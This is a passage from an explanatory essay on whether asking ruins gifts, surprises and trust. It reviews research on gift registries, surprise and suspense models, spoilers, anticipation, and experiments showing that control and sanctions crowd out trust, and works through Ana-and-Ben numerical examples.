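If the present is wrong, the same calculation gives 0.2. A requested present leaves Ben's belief at 0.5, because either kind of giver could have bought it. An unprompted present is equally likely to be right or wrong before he opens it, so his belief afterwards also averages 0.5. The same would hold with other numbers, because beliefs revised by Bayes's rule always average out to where they started. Asking deprives Ben of good news about Ana half the time and spares him bad news the other half, so it causes an expected loss only if some further condition holds.

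Ben might use the information to decide whether to move in with her, which would be worth 1 to him if she is attentive and −1.5 if she isn't. If he puts the chance that she is attentive at 0.5, moving in is worth −0.25 on average, so he should stay where he is. After a right present, moving in is worth 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so he should do it, but after a wrong one he should stay. An unprompted present therefore leaves him 0.25 better off on average than a requested one. This gain is the *value of information*, how much better the best decision becomes, on average, once a fact is known. A birthday present would be an odd basis for this decision, though, and a couple who have been together for years have better evidence about each other.

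Ben might also simply enjoy believing that Ana is attentive. Asking leaves him worse off on average if a rise in his confidence from 0.5 to 0.8 would please him more than a fall to 0.2 would hurt him, and better off if the fall would hurt more.

Ana, however, may know which kind of giver she is. If she is attentive, Ben's belief that she is attentive will average 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 after an unprompted present, so asking makes her look worse. If she is inattentive, it will average only 0.32, so asking makes her look better. Inattentive givers should therefore ask more often, and once recipients notice this, asking counts against the giver. If 20% of attentive givers and 60% of inattentive ones ask, Ben's belief falls to 0.25 when Ana asks. Then even inattentive givers would look better if they guessed. A couple could therefore avoid the question even though both would have preferred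 the right present.

The remaining possibility is that Ben values being understood without having to explain himself, apart from anything he learns from it. Suppose the right present is worth £200 to him in use and the wrong one £120. A requested present is always right, so it is worth £200. An unprompted one is worth more on average only if getting it right without asking adds enough value to make up for the mistakes.

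| | Attentive giver | Inattentive giver | Ben can't tell which |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the right present without asking | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Ben's average belief after an unprompted present | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.5 |
| Average worth in use of an unprompted present | £184 | £136 | £160 |
| Extra worth that "right without asking" must have | £20 | £320 | £80 |

The amount in the last row is much smaller for an attentive giver because she makes fewer mistakes and succeeds more often. It is part of the sentimental value that Waldfogel and his successors asked people to ignore, so we cannot tell from their surveys whether real presents reach that amount.

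### Did recipients prefer what they had requested?

According to an article in The Free Market (1997), a publication of the Ludwig von Mises Institute, Solnick and Hemenway found that recipients valued requested gifts less than unrequested ones. This is weak evidence, because the article reports the finding second-hand in an attack on Waldfogel and doesn't give the size of the difference.

Even if the report is accurate, requested gifts may have scored lower because of what they were, not because they were requested. People might ask for dull necessities and leave the luxuries to others. Waldfogel suspected that Solnick and Hemenway's respondents had included sentimental value despite the instructions. That would be a flaw in a study of material waste, but it matters less here, because a study of what a request takes away should include sentimental value.

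Francesca Gino and Francis Flynn reached the opposite conclusion in *Give them what they want* (2011). Stanford GSB's *Give Them the Gift They're Expecting* (2011) describes their five studies. In one, people recalled wedding presents that guests had either chosen from a registry (the couple's list of presents they wanted) or thought of themselves. In another, people imagined giving a birthday present to a spouse, or receiving one from a spouse, when the recipient had supplied a list.

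In the most informative study, which used real presents, recipients made an Amazon wish list of ten products costing $20 to $30. Some givers chose from the list, while others thought of a gift themselves at a similar price. Recipients appreciated the listed gifts more and rated them as more thoughtful and more personal, which the givers had not expected. This result counts against the signalling models, in which an unrequested gift should be better evidence of thought.

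In the remaining studies, givers predicted recipients' reactions better when the recipient had named one gift instead of a list. Recipients appreciated money even more than the things they had asked for. The British Psychological Society quotes Gino and Flynn's advice to name one big wish instead of making a big wish list.

However, there is now reason to be cautious about these results. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in May 2025 over data in other papers, a decision she disputes. The Many Co-Authors project asked all 143 of her co-authors where the data in their joint papers had come from, and published their answers without checking them. Its entry for the gift paper lists Gino as having collected the data for all five studies. This doesn't show that anything is wrong with the studies, but it means Flynn's involvement gives no independent assurance about where the data came from. The conclusion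 therefore needs support from researchers who collected their own data.

In *Ask and You Shall (Not) Receive*, Ward and Broniarczyk recruited 90 students from campus groups and paired each giver with a recipient who was either a close friend or a more distant one. The recipients rated five clocks, five lamps and five picture frames, and put their favourite of each on a registry for an imaginary birthday. A day later, the givers saw the five lamps, learned which one was on the registry, and chose one to give. Recipients then imagined receiving that lamp and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 10. Lamps from the registry scored 8.4 on average, and the others 6.6.

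This agrees with Gino and Flynn, but it isn't a replication of their studies. The recipients had already picked their favourite of the five lamps, so any lamp not on the registry was one they liked less or, at best, equally. No giver could find a wonderful lamp the recipient had never seen, which is what people hope for from an unprompted present.

Gino and Flynn's wish-list study has a similar problem. Its unrequested gifts included all the bad ideas, so we can learn from their average whether givers do better by following a list. But to find out whether asking spoils a gift, researchers would have to give the same object to two groups of recipients after asking only one group what they wanted. None of these studies did so, and while they suggest that requested gifts are better on average, they leave open whether the request itself made those gifts worse.

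### Why close friends ignore the list

Ward and Broniarczyk were mainly interested in the givers. 61% of givers rejected the registry lamp when the recipient was a close friend, compared with 23% when the friend was distant. When close friends chose something else, average satisfaction was 6.4, compared with 9.3 when they kept to the registry. For distant friends, the difference was small and could easily have been due to chance.

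Close friends may ignore a registry partly because they want credit for the gift, even if they also sincerely think they can do better. Ward and Broniarczyk asked 83 people to choose a housewarming present for a close friend who liked classic design. The options included a merely practical lamp from the registry, a classic lamp, and a modern lamp that givers tended to like best themselves. Half the participants learned that a Secret Santa website would later reveal their name to the friend, and the other half that it never would. This should have made no difference if they only wanted the friend to have the best lamp, but 40% chose the classic lamp when they would get the credit and only 15% did when they would stay anonymous.

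Few people in either group picked the modern lamp, so they weren't simply buying what they liked themselves. Many seem to have wanted the friend to see that they knew her taste. The occasion made some difference. *Why Your Close Friends Don't Buy You What You Want*, a McCombs School of Business interview about the research, reports that close friends departed from a housewarming registry almost half the time and from a wedding registry about a third of the time, more than double the rate for distant friends.

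In another experiment, Ward and Broniarczyk found that close friends felt more torn than distant ones between the registry lamp and the classic one. They also argue that close friends resolve the conflict by persuading themselves that the recipient would like the more personal present best, so it would be too harsh to call this vanity. When Ana says that Ben would hate being asked, she may be right, or she may be describing her own wish to be the person who guessed. If it is mostly her own wish, Ben may get a worse present as a result.

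In Carnegie Mellon University's *Research Finds Gift Givers Too Focused on "Wow" Factor*, the psychologist Jeff Galak says that givers think about the moment when the recipient opens the present, while recipients think about how useful it will be over time. A vacuum cleaner, for example, may disappoint on Christmas morning but turn out to be the best present months later. The university's summary lists unrequested gifts, given in an effort to surprise, among givers' common errors.

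### Not wanting to be asked

Many recipients still don't want to be asked. In *How Romantic Partners Prefer to Be Gifted*, Epstain, Bar Ner and colleagues surveyed 222 people in romantic relationships at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. Participants read about two ways a partner might choose a present for them, by relying on what the partner already knew or by asking. Relying on existing knowledge was preferred by 75.7% of them, and asking by 24.3%.

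The majority may be less firm than this suggests. In an earlier study from the same laboratory (Mann, Alatawne and Eyal, 2025), 51.2% preferred the partner to rely on existing knowledge, 26.7% preferred to be asked, and about a fifth chose neither. Roughly a quarter wanted to be asked in both studies, so most of the difference seems to come from people with no strong view who had to choose. Three-quarters of the participants in the larger survey were women, and the average age was 29.

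Participants who wanted their partner to rely on existing knowledge mostly wanted to see effort and care, or to avoid making an effort themselves. They also enjoyed surprises somewhat more than the others did. Those who wanted to be asked mainly wanted to feel understood, and participants as a whole rated asking as the better way for a partner to show understanding. Prendergast and Stole's model would suggest the reverse, because in it the unprompted gift proves the giver's knowledge. Perhaps these people feel that a partner who asks takes their wishes seriously.

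The 75.7% includes people who dislike the effort of answering, which is a different objection from thinking that a request spoils the present. These people would be just as happy with the binoculars if someone else had filled in the form.

Still, a majority in the survey prefers not to be asked, while the experiments suggest that people like requested gifts more. The simplest explanation is that the survey and the experiments measured different things. Survey participants were saying how a partner should choose a gift, and they probably pictured a partner who chooses well. Recipients in the experiments were judging gifts they had received, or imagined receiving, including bad ones.

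A person can consistently report liking requested presents more and still prefer that a particular giver not ask. To extend the earlier example, suppose Ben values the right present £50 more when the giver chose it without asking. He then values a correct guess at £250, a requested present at £200 and a wrong guess at £120. In an experiment with randomly chosen givers who guess correctly half the time, unrequested presents would be worth £185 to him on average, so he would report liking requested ones more. But if he thinks Ana guesses correctly 80% of the time, her guesses are worth £224 to him on average, and he would rather she didn't ask. If her success rate is below about 62%, he should prefer that she ask.

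Whether people like Ben are right then depends on how well their partners know them. Epstain and colleagues cite research showing that asking is the most effective way to predict what someone wants, and that people undervalue it. The close friends in Ward and Broniarczyk's experiment also did worst when they ignored the registry, although the limited choice of lamps put them at a disadvantage. In Waldfogel's figures, however, gifts that partners and friends chose unaided lost little of their value. On this evidence, Ben may be right to be confident in Ana, or he may be overestimating her.

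People may also like one present more but be more touched by another. Ellingsen and Johannesson describe a field experiment in which Sebastian Kube, Michel Maréchal and Clemens Puppe (2010) gave temporary workers an unexpected gift before they started a job. Some received cash and others received an object of the same value, whose price they knew. Other people from the same pool told the researchers they would prefer the cash but thought the object was a more convincing sign of kindness. The workers who received cash barely responded to it, but those who received the object worked noticeably harder. Nobody in this experiment had requested a gift, so it doesn't directly test the effect of asking. But it does show that a rating of how much people want a gift can miss much of its effect, and researchers who asked Ben only how satisfied he was with his binoculars might miss it too.

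## What are surprise and spontaneity worth, and does advance notice remove them?

Ben's binoculars would magnify equally well whether or not he expected them, so any value in the surprise must lie in how the present compares with his expectations. Economists have modeled this kind of value, and psychologists have measured how much people appreciate things they didn't expect. In the economists' models, asking a question beforehand can remove most of the surprise. But the experiments suggest that surprise usually has a modest effect on enjoyment, and some people would rather be told.

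### Enjoyment that depends on expectations

Ordinary game theory assumes that how much people like an outcome depends only on what happens, so a party is worth the same to Ben no matter how likely he thought it was. John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti dropped this assumption in 1989. In their "psychological games", a person's enjoyment can also depend on beliefs, including what other people believe.

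Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020), in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, give the example of a taxi passenger who feels guilty when she lets a driver down:

utility = (M − t) − θ × max(τ − t, 0)

Here M is the money in her wallet, t is her tip, τ is the tip the driver expects, and θ is the guilt she feels for each pound her tip falls short of that. Suppose she has £40, θ is 2 and the driver expects £5. A £3 tip gives her a payoff of 37 − 4 = 33, a £5 tip gives her 35, and a £6 tip gives her 34, so she tips £5. If he expected £8, she would tip £8 for the same ride.

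Bradley Ruffle applied the idea to presents in *Gift giving with emotions* (1999). In the model, recipients feel surprise or disappointment, and givers feel pride or embarrassment, depending on how the gift compares with what each of them expected. A recipient who is certain what she will get feels no surprise, so a giver can surprise her only by being somewhat unpredictable. Ruffle also found that every stable pattern of giving in the model leaves the giver worse off, even counting the emotions. According to Vanhamme and colleagues, nobody has supported the model with data.

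*Surprising Gifts* (Khalmetski, Ockenfels and Werner, 2015) reports experiments in which one person divided a sum of money and the other had to accept the split. The researchers expected some givers to care mainly about not falling short of the recipient's expectations, and others to care mainly about exceeding them. When givers said what they would give at many levels of expectation, some gave more as the recipient expected more, while others gave less. These patterns largely cancelled out in the average, which may be why an earlier experiment had found no link between expectations and giving.

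Asking Ben would raise his expectations, and would therefore affect givers differently. A giver who dreads disappointing him would try harder, while one who enjoys surprising him would lose part of her reason to be generous. This extrapolates from small sums of money given between strangers, but it suggests that asking can change both how much someone gives and how much the recipient enjoys it.

### Measuring surprise and suspense

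Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015), in *Suspense and Surprise*, proposed a way to measure these feelings from beliefs alone. A moment is surprising if someone's beliefs have just moved a long way. It is suspenseful if they may be about to. In symbols, where μₜ(θ) is the probability that a person gives to outcome θ at time t:

- **Surprise** = u( Σ over θ of [μₜ(θ) − μₜ₋₁(θ)]² )
- **Suspense** = u( the average, over what the person might learn next, of Σ over θ of [μₜ₊₁(θ) − μₜ(θ)]² )

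The function u turns these sums into enjoyment. In the simplest version, u is a square root, so surprise is how far the beliefs have moved, and suspense is roughly how far they are expected to move.

Suppose Ben thinks there is a 5% chance that his friends are waiting behind the living-room door. If they are, his belief rises to 100%, a movement of 0.95. But if Ana asked him last week whether he would rather see his old colleagues or his cousins, he might now put the chance at 60%, and the party would move his belief by only 0.40. The formulas also count the change in the probability of "no party", which multiplies every figure in the table by √2 but doesn't affect the comparison.

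| | Nobody asked | Ana asked |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's belief before he opens the door | 5% | 60% |
| Suspense at the door | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| Surprise if there is a party | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Surprise if there is no party | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The question removes more than half of the surprise at the door but more than doubles the suspense. It also makes finding the living room empty a real disappointment, which matters if Ana asks before knowing whether she can book anyone.

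In the simplest version of the model, however, the question doesn't reduce the total amount of surprise. Ben's belief moved by 0.55 when Ana asked and by another 0.40 at the door, for the same total of 0.95. To explain why it seems a waste that he had most of his surprise over breakfast, we have to assume that surprise is worth more at some moments than at others. Ely and colleagues allow for this by giving each period its own weight. If a change in belief at the door counts double, the unannounced party scores 2 × 0.95 = 1.90, while the party Ana asked about scores 0.55 + 2 × 0.40 = 1.35. The question then removes 29% of the value of the surprise instead of 58%.

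The model also implies, awkwardly for surprise parties, that a stream of hints would entertain Ben more than a single reveal. Ely and colleagues show that revealing everything at once produces the least suspense and surprise on average, which they say is why people dislike spoilers. But they had mystery novels and tennis in mind, and they mention rival models in which people prefer to get news all at once. A birthday may fit those models better, particularly if Ben finds hints tiresome.

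There is some evidence that the definitions fit entertainment. *Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (2021) tested the definition of suspense with a card game based on blackjack, and participants' behaviour supported it. *Unscripted drama* (Forrest, Tena and colleagues, 2019) used nearly 50,000 minute-by-minute audience figures from televised English Premier League matches and found that suspense and surprise both helped to draw viewers. What the paper calls shock, the gap between the current chances and those before kick-off, also mattered. If Ben likewise compares his party with what he expected before anyone said anything, the movement is still 0.95 and he loses very little because of Ana's question.

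### Why a yearly surprise party stops surprising

If Ana gave Ben a surprise party every year, he would learn to expect it. Ely and colleagues point out that if readers of a mystery reasonably believe there is a 90% chance that the butler did it, the butler must be guilty in 90% of such books. If an author always overturned the obvious solution, readers would soon ignore the clues.

The same arithmetic applies to birthdays. Suppose Ana holds a party in a fraction q of years and Ben knows her habits. A party raises his belief by 1 − q, and a year without one lowers it by q. The average movement is:

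q × (1 − q) − (1 − q) × q = 0

If she holds a party one year in ten, Ben gets one rise of 0.9 and nine drops of 0.1. He may hardly notice the drops, which would make rare parties worthwhile. But he can't have a pleasant surprise every year, because he would come to expect it.

He could quickly come to expect a party. Suppose he starts by putting the chance at 5% and gives that guess as much weight as evidence from two birthdays. He puts the chance of another party at 37% after the first, 53% after the second and 62% after the third. The fourth party therefore moves his belief by only 38 percentage points, slightly less than the first would have if Ana had asked him about it beforehand.

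To keep parties surprising, Ana has to let some birthdays pass without one, even though a party would be more fun every time. Ely and colleagues call this a commitment problem, and their novelist has it too, since she must publish some books without a twist. Geanakoplos, in *The Hangman's Paradox and Newcomb's Paradox as Psychological Games*, studied an extreme version, in which an executioner wants to hang a prisoner on a day the prisoner doesn't expect. Imagine that Ana promises Ben an unexpected party on one evening this week. It can't be Sunday, because by Sunday morning he would know. But then Saturday is the last possible evening, so he can rule that out too, and so on back to Monday. Ely and colleagues explain that Geanakoplos's executioner cannot surprise the prisoner because he can't commit to a plan. Ana could do better by drawing the evening from a hat and sticking to the result.

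Ana can also surprise Ben with what the treat is after he has learned that there will be one. Suppose he knows she has planned an outing and thinks 20 kinds are equally likely. With n equally likely possibilities, the formula gives a surprise of √(1 − 1/n) when he learns which one it is, or 0.97 when n is 20. If she asks whether he minds heights, and he narrows the possibilities to four, the surprise is still 0.87, a loss of about 11%. Asking about the details of a treat that Ben already expects therefore removes much less surprise than asking something that reveals there will be a treat. Ana can repeat this sort of surprise every year if she keeps changing the outing.

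All these calculations assume that Ben has a list of possibilities in mind. Ely and colleagues make the same assumption about mysteries, where the murderer is always somebody the reader has already met. But the best surprise may be something Ben has never thought of, and then a question such as "Have you ever wanted to go gliding?" can damage the surprise just by adding gliding to his list.

### Do people appreciate what they did not expect?

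In *The Surprise of Reaching Out* (2023), Peggy Liu and colleagues reported 13 studies of people getting in touch with someone unprompted. In two of them, students wrote a short message to a friend on campus they had lost touch with (adding a small gift in one study) and predicted how much the friend would appreciate it. The experimenters delivered the messages and asked the friends, who appreciated the contact more than the senders had predicted.

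Clearer Thinking's *Report #7* describes a replication of another of these studies. In the replication, 742 people each thought of an acquaintance they usually enjoyed meeting. Half imagined contacting that person after a long gap and rated how appreciative, grateful, thankful and pleased the person would be. The other half imagined the acquaintance contacting them and rated their own reactions. On a scale from 1 to 7, recipients' ratings averaged 4.77 and senders' predictions averaged 4.46. The difference is a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.25), which means that in a random pairing of a recipient and a sender, the recipient would give the higher rating about 57% of the time. In the original study of 201 people, the corresponding averages were 4.81 and 4.36 (d = 0.32).

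This replication confirms that senders underestimate how much recipients appreciate being contacted, but it didn't test whether surprise is the reason. In several of their other studies, Liu and colleagues found that recipients paid more attention than senders to how surprising the contact was, and that recipients who paid more attention to this were more appreciative. Senders also underestimated by more when the context was more surprising and when the two people were less close. These results fit the surprise explanation, but the link between attention to surprise and appreciation is a correlation, and distant acquaintances differ from close friends in many other ways.

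These studies did not measure how asking first affects the value of a message, because none compared an unannounced message with one the sender had asked permission to send. The findings are more relevant to the decision to ask, since someone who underestimates how welcome a message will be is likely to check first, or not write at all, when she could simply have written.

*Surprise me! On the impact of unexpected benefits on other-praising gratitude expressions* (Weiss, Burgmer and Lange, 2020) comes closer to measuring the effect of surprise itself. Just after Christmas 2016, the researchers asked 249 Americans to write a thank-you note for a present they had received. The more unexpected the present was, the more people praised the giver, for instance for the effort involved. How happy they were with the object instead predicted how much they wrote about its benefits to themselves.

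Weiss and colleagues then ran three experiments. In two, people recalled a kindness that they either had or had not expected. In the third, German students imagined being helped at work by a colleague who either had helped before or never had. Across all 939 participants, unexpected kindness increased praise for the giver by 0.15 standard deviations, though the third experiment showed no clear effect on its own. Whether the kindness was expected made almost no difference to how much people wanted to talk about how they had benefited (0.03 standard deviations).

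If these results carry over to presents, asking Ben would slightly reduce the credit he gives Ana and barely change his pleasure in the binoculars. That would fit the idea that an unprompted act matters mostly as evidence about the person who did it. But participants in these experiments expected a kindness because of the giver's habits or the situation. Researchers did not test the effect of a request, which could do more harm than an ordinary expectation.

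### Scheduled fun and spoiled stories

An activity can be spontaneous without surprising anyone. If Ana and Ben decide on a whim to go for coffee, neither surprises the other, but the outing still feels different from one they planned two weeks earlier. In *The Calendar Mindset* (2016), Gabriela Tonietto and Selin Malkoc found over 13 studies that scheduling a leisure activity made it feel more like work, and that people looked forward to it less and enjoyed it less.

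Tonietto and Malkoc offered students free coffee and cookies during the exam period. Some had a ticket for a specific time, and others could come any time in a two-hour window. Those with a fixed time enjoyed the break less. The loss disappeared when people scheduled only roughly, and the researchers concluded that fixed times reduce enjoyment, not that spontaneity adds something special. An assistant that asks Ana "Shall we say Saturday afternoon?" should therefore do less damage than one that asks her to confirm 3:15.

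Later work suggests that spontaneity can also matter because of what it reveals. *The Preference for Spontaneity in Entertainment* (Rifkin, Du and Cutright, 2023) found that audiences liked performances more when they believed them to be spontaneous, because the performer then seemed more authentic. A looser schedule would not have this effect, since the performer could still have written the joke last week. Similarly, Ana doesn't mind whether Ben's peonies arrive at six or seven, but she would mind if a reminder had prompted them. An act done because of a prompt isn't spontaneous, which is also why nobody can obey the command "Be spontaneous!"

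Spoilers are a harsher test of advance notice because they reveal everything. In *Story Spoilers Don't Spoil Stories* (2011), Jonathan Leavitt and Nicholas Christenfeld gave more than 800 students short stories, including mysteries and stories with a twist. Some students first read a paragraph that gave away the ending, and on average they enjoyed the stories more. Ely and colleagues, whose model predicts the opposite, object that this happened only when the spoiler was announced separately, not when it was part of the text. Readers of an announced spoiler may have guessed what the experimenters were looking for and answered accordingly.

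Benjamin Johnson and Judith Rosenbaum got a different result in *Spoiler Alert* (2015), an experiment in which 412 students found spoiled stories less fun and less suspenseful. The disagreement leaves it unclear whether spoilers do harm on average, but neither study suggests that knowing the ending ruins a story. Ely and colleagues note that novels and matches also offer pleasures that don't depend on uncertainty, such as elegant prose and skilled play. A party also has food and friends, so Ben would probably still enjoy most of the evening if a question gave the surprise away. But a party, unlike a story, has a giver whose thoughtfulness he might have admired.

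### People who would rather know

Some people dislike being surprised. Vanhamme and colleagues collected questionnaires from 48 people and interviewed eight more about surprising gifts between partners, relatives and friends. They found that some givers who like surprising others would prefer not to be surprised themselves. They also found that even people who like surprising gifts may give or ask for unsurprising ones to avoid disappointment. The sample was small and recruited through personal contacts, so we can't tell from it how common these attitudes are.

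Such a wish is consistent if the person doubts that the giver will guess right. So when Ben sends Ana a link to the binoculars, she shouldn't conclude that he doesn't value surprise.

Surprise matters even less when a bad one would be hard to bear. Vanhamme and colleagues cite research on people dying of AIDS, who discussed their last gifts with the recipients, or let them choose, because nobody wanted a mistake. Ely and colleagues say that people don't want suspense when the stakes are too high, as when they are waiting for the outcome of an operation. Ben might enjoy not knowing where he is going for dinner but hate not knowing whether his estranged brother will be there.

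Advance notice also gives people something to look forward to. In 1987, George Loewenstein asked students how much they would pay for a kiss from a film star of their choice, and they offered more for a kiss in three days than for an immediate one. Jeroen Nawijn and colleagues (2010) surveyed 1,530 Dutch adults and found that those with a holiday coming up were happier than those without one. After the trip, only people who had found it very relaxing were still happier than those who had stayed at home. People who book holidays may differ in other ways from those who don't, but if anticipation accounts for much of the pleasure, a surprise trip to Lisbon deprives Ben of weeks of that enjoyment.

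Ana may find this hard to accept, because she gets to see Ben's face. Adelle Yang and Oleg Urminsky found in *The Smile-Seeking Hypothesis* (2018) that givers often passed over the present they thought would satisfy the recipient most and chose the one they expected to get the best reaction. This preference weakened when they didn't expect to hand over the gift in person. In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Pick Gifts That Will “Wow” Rather Than Satisfy Recipients*, Yang says that the pleasure people take in others' displays of emotion is more powerful than previously thought. Ana's enjoyment of the moment counts for something, but if she refuses to give Ben any notice, she may partly be protecting her own pleasure.

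She can tell Ben part of the plan. If she asks him a month ahead to keep a Saturday free, he loses the surprise that something is happening but gains a month of looking forward to it, and she avoids a clash with his plans. The destination can still surprise him almost as much as before. She can also ask whether he would like that arrangement without giving much away, provided she asks in spring, when no birthday is near. If a conversation about surprises in general raises his estimate of a party from 5% to 8%, his surprise falls only from 0.95 to 0.92.

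## Can asking and checking damage trust?

Ben has promised to drive Ana's mother to a hospital appointment at nine on Friday. Ana could rely on his promise, ask him on Thursday to confirm, or have her assistant track his phone during the drive. Each further step makes it more likely that her mother arrives on time. It may also damage the trust between Ana and Ben, which Ana values, even though there is no surprise to spoil and Ben knows what he has to do.

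### What trusting someone involves

People rely on many things without trusting them. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the moral philosopher Annette Baier gives the example of Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If he overslept, they might be disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Baier thought that trust, unlike this kind of reliance, depends on the other person's goodwill. Someone who trusts accepts that the other person could harm her, but doesn't expect him to. So *trust* here means relying on someone's goodwill while leaving them able to let you down.

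Trusting someone includes giving them some discretion. If Ana trusts Ben with her mother's journey, she lets him decide whether to take the ring road. But this discretion has limits. Baier describes a babysitter who decides the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. Even if her motives are kind, she has taken charge of more than the parents entrusted to her.

Baier also imagines a husband who trusts his wife with the care of their children, partly because she would lose her income and the children if she defied him. He still trusts her to a degree as long as he thinks she has some goodwill. If he decides that she obeys only out of fear, he is relying on a threat, and it would then make sense to leave her almost no discretion.

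Baier drew a test from cases like this. A trust relationship is morally bad to the extent that either person relies on something in the other that would weaken if the other knew about this reliance. Ben can tell Ana without harm that he relies on her love, but not that he relies on her never reading the bank statements. Good trust should therefore survive full disclosure, which seems to imply that asking about it is safe.

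But Baier warned against using her own test too freely. Trust, she wrote, is a fragile plant that "may not endure inspection of its roots", even if the roots were healthy beforehand. Weeks of questions might destroy Ana and Ben's trust, even if it could survive both of them knowing everything about it. Baier therefore suggested leaving trust alone unless some distrust already exists. She admitted that this is a risky bet, because people in an unjust relationship may also leave their trust unexamined.

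Pettit (2004), in *Trust, Reliance and the Internet*, adds that trust can help produce the reliability it assumes. On his account, Ana trusts Ben in the full sense when she shows him that she is relying on him and expects this to give him a further reason to do what she needs. He may respond because he is trustworthy and cares about her need, or because he wants to keep the good opinion she has shown of him. If she also asks for his location, she withholds some of that good opinion until she has seen the evidence, so he has less to live up to.

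### What a demand for proof changes

A demand for proof also changes what Ana can learn from Ben's behaviour. Asking him what he wanted had a similar effect, because her present could no longer show how well she knew him. Suppose she thinks he is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, that a reliable person keeps 95% of such promises, and that an unreliable one keeps half of them when nobody is checking. By Bayes's rule, the chance that Ben is reliable rises to 0.66 after he keeps one unchecked promise and to 0.96 after he keeps five in a row. If Ana's assistant tracks every errand, and an unreliable person who knows this also keeps 95% of his promises, Ana's mother reaches more of her appointments. But after Ben has kept five promises, Ana still puts the chance that he is reliable at 0.5. If she later stops checking, she will have no more reason to rely on him than when she started.

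Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan tested something close to this in 2002. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers* describes one of their experiments. A player with $8 could keep it or pass it to a partner, which tripled it to $24. The partner could then split the money equally or keep $20 and return $4. Some players learned that their partner had chosen a binding contract, then learned after two rounds that the partner had rejected it. All of these players passed the money on while the contract was in place, but only about 40% did after it was removed. In pairs that never had a contract, about 86% of players passed the money on at the start, and trust did not fall in the third round.

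Malhotra and Murnighan concluded that players with contracts had attributed their partner's good behaviour to the contract. That fits the arithmetic above, but it can't be the whole explanation, because trust fell well below the level among people who had no history of contracts. Some of the drop was probably a reaction to the rejection, since a partner who turns down a contract he used to accept has given a fairly good reason for suspicion.

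### Fines and forced minimums

Checking may also change how the other person behaves. *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism* (Fehr and Rockenbach, 2003) describes an experiment in which two anonymous players, an investor and a trustee, started with 10 money units each. The investor could send any part of his units to the trustee, and the experimenters tripled the amount sent. The investor also named an amount he wanted back, and the trustee chose how much to return. In a second version, the investor could announce beforehand that the trustee would lose 4 units if he returned less than that amount.

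| | No fine available | Fine available, investor declined it | Investor threatened the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of players | 24 | 15 | 30 |
| Average amount sent | 6.5 | 8.7 | 6.8 |
| Average amount returned | 7.8 | 12.5 | 6.0 |
| Returned, as a share of the tripled amount | 41% | 48% | 30% |
| Investor's final earnings | 11.3 | 13.8 | 9.2 |

Trustees returned the least when investors threatened them, and the most when investors could have threatened them but chose not to. The investors who chose not to had also sent more money, which encourages generosity. But after Fehr and Rockenbach controlled for the amounts sent and requested, the threat was still associated with trustees returning about 4.6 units less.

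The harm depended heavily on what the investor asked for. When he demanded a share that would leave him better off than the trustee, threatened trustees returned 22% of the tripled amount and unthreatened ones 60%. When the demand was fair, threatened trustees returned 35% and unthreatened ones 43%, a gap that could easily be chance. So people seem to resent a sanction much more when someone uses it to get more than a fair share. Ana's wish for her mother to get to hospital isn't greedy, so on this evidence Ben might not mind a check very much.

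Fehr and Rockenbach showed 50 new investors how the earlier trustees had behaved. Even after learning what the threat of a fine cost investors, 34 of them made it. The researchers put this down to a wish to punish cheats.

In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) used a milder form of control. One player held 120 points and decided how many to give to a second, who received two points for each one given. The second player could first impose a minimum. When the available minimum was 5 points, the first player gave about 12 on average if the second imposed it and about 25 if the second did not. With a minimum of 10 the gap was smaller, and with 20 it almost vanished, because the rule forced selfish players to give enough to offset what generous ones held back. Most of those who gave less under control said they took it as a sign of distrust.

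Later results are weaker. Anthony Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2012) repeated the tests of the low and medium minimums four times, with 476 people. Control again made many people less generous, but usually not enough to leave the controlling player worse off. The entry *The Hidden Costs of Control* in FORRT's directory of replications lists the outcome as "mixed".

*Incentives and Group Identity* (Masella, Meier and Zahn, 2012) found that control did as much harm within groups as between them. The researchers sorted 128 students in Mannheim into two groups, supposedly by their taste in paintings by Klee and Kandinsky, and had each group work together on a quiz. The students then played a version of Falk and Kosfeld's game with a minimum of a single point. Students controlled by someone in their own group hadn't expected it and were disappointed, while those controlled by someone in the other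 group saw more hostility in the same act. Ben presumably expects Ana not to check on him, so he could be disappointed in the same way if she did. But the groups formed and dissolved within 45 minutes, so the experiment is limited evidence about couples.

None of these experiments tested the effect of asking a question. "Are you still all right for Friday?" doesn't restrict what Ben can do, as a fine or a minimum would, and he may hear it as interest in Ana's mother. The experiments therefore support a warning about surveillance and penalties better than one about asking. Most of them also measured generosity between strangers, whereas Ana might mind losing Ben's goodwill even if he drove just as punctually.

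### What people learn from a missing clause

Economists have used the fear of signalling distrust to explain why contracts leave so much out. *Contractual incompleteness as a signal of trust* (Herold, 2010) models an employer who hires a worker who may or may not be dedicated to the project. A complete contract, with fines and explicit incentives, would protect the employer against a bad worker. But proposing one reveals that she suspects the worker is bad, which matters if part of the job can't be written into a contract.

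Suppose Ana is hiring a builder, and a penalty clause for delay would save her £300 if he turned out to be unreliable. If he sees that she doubts him, he takes less care over details no contract could list, which costs her £100. If Ana puts the chance that he is unreliable at 10%, the clause would save her £30 on average, which is less than £100, so she leaves it out. If she puts it at 60%, the clause would save her £180, so she includes it. Only confident clients leave the clause out, so the builder is right to judge a client's confidence by whether she includes it.

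Evidence from real contracts is consistent with part of this account. *Trust and Contracts* (2020) found that consulting agreements in the United States became more complete after an event that reduced trust between the parties. A consultant who receives an unusually thorough draft may therefore have reason to wonder whether the client distrusts them.

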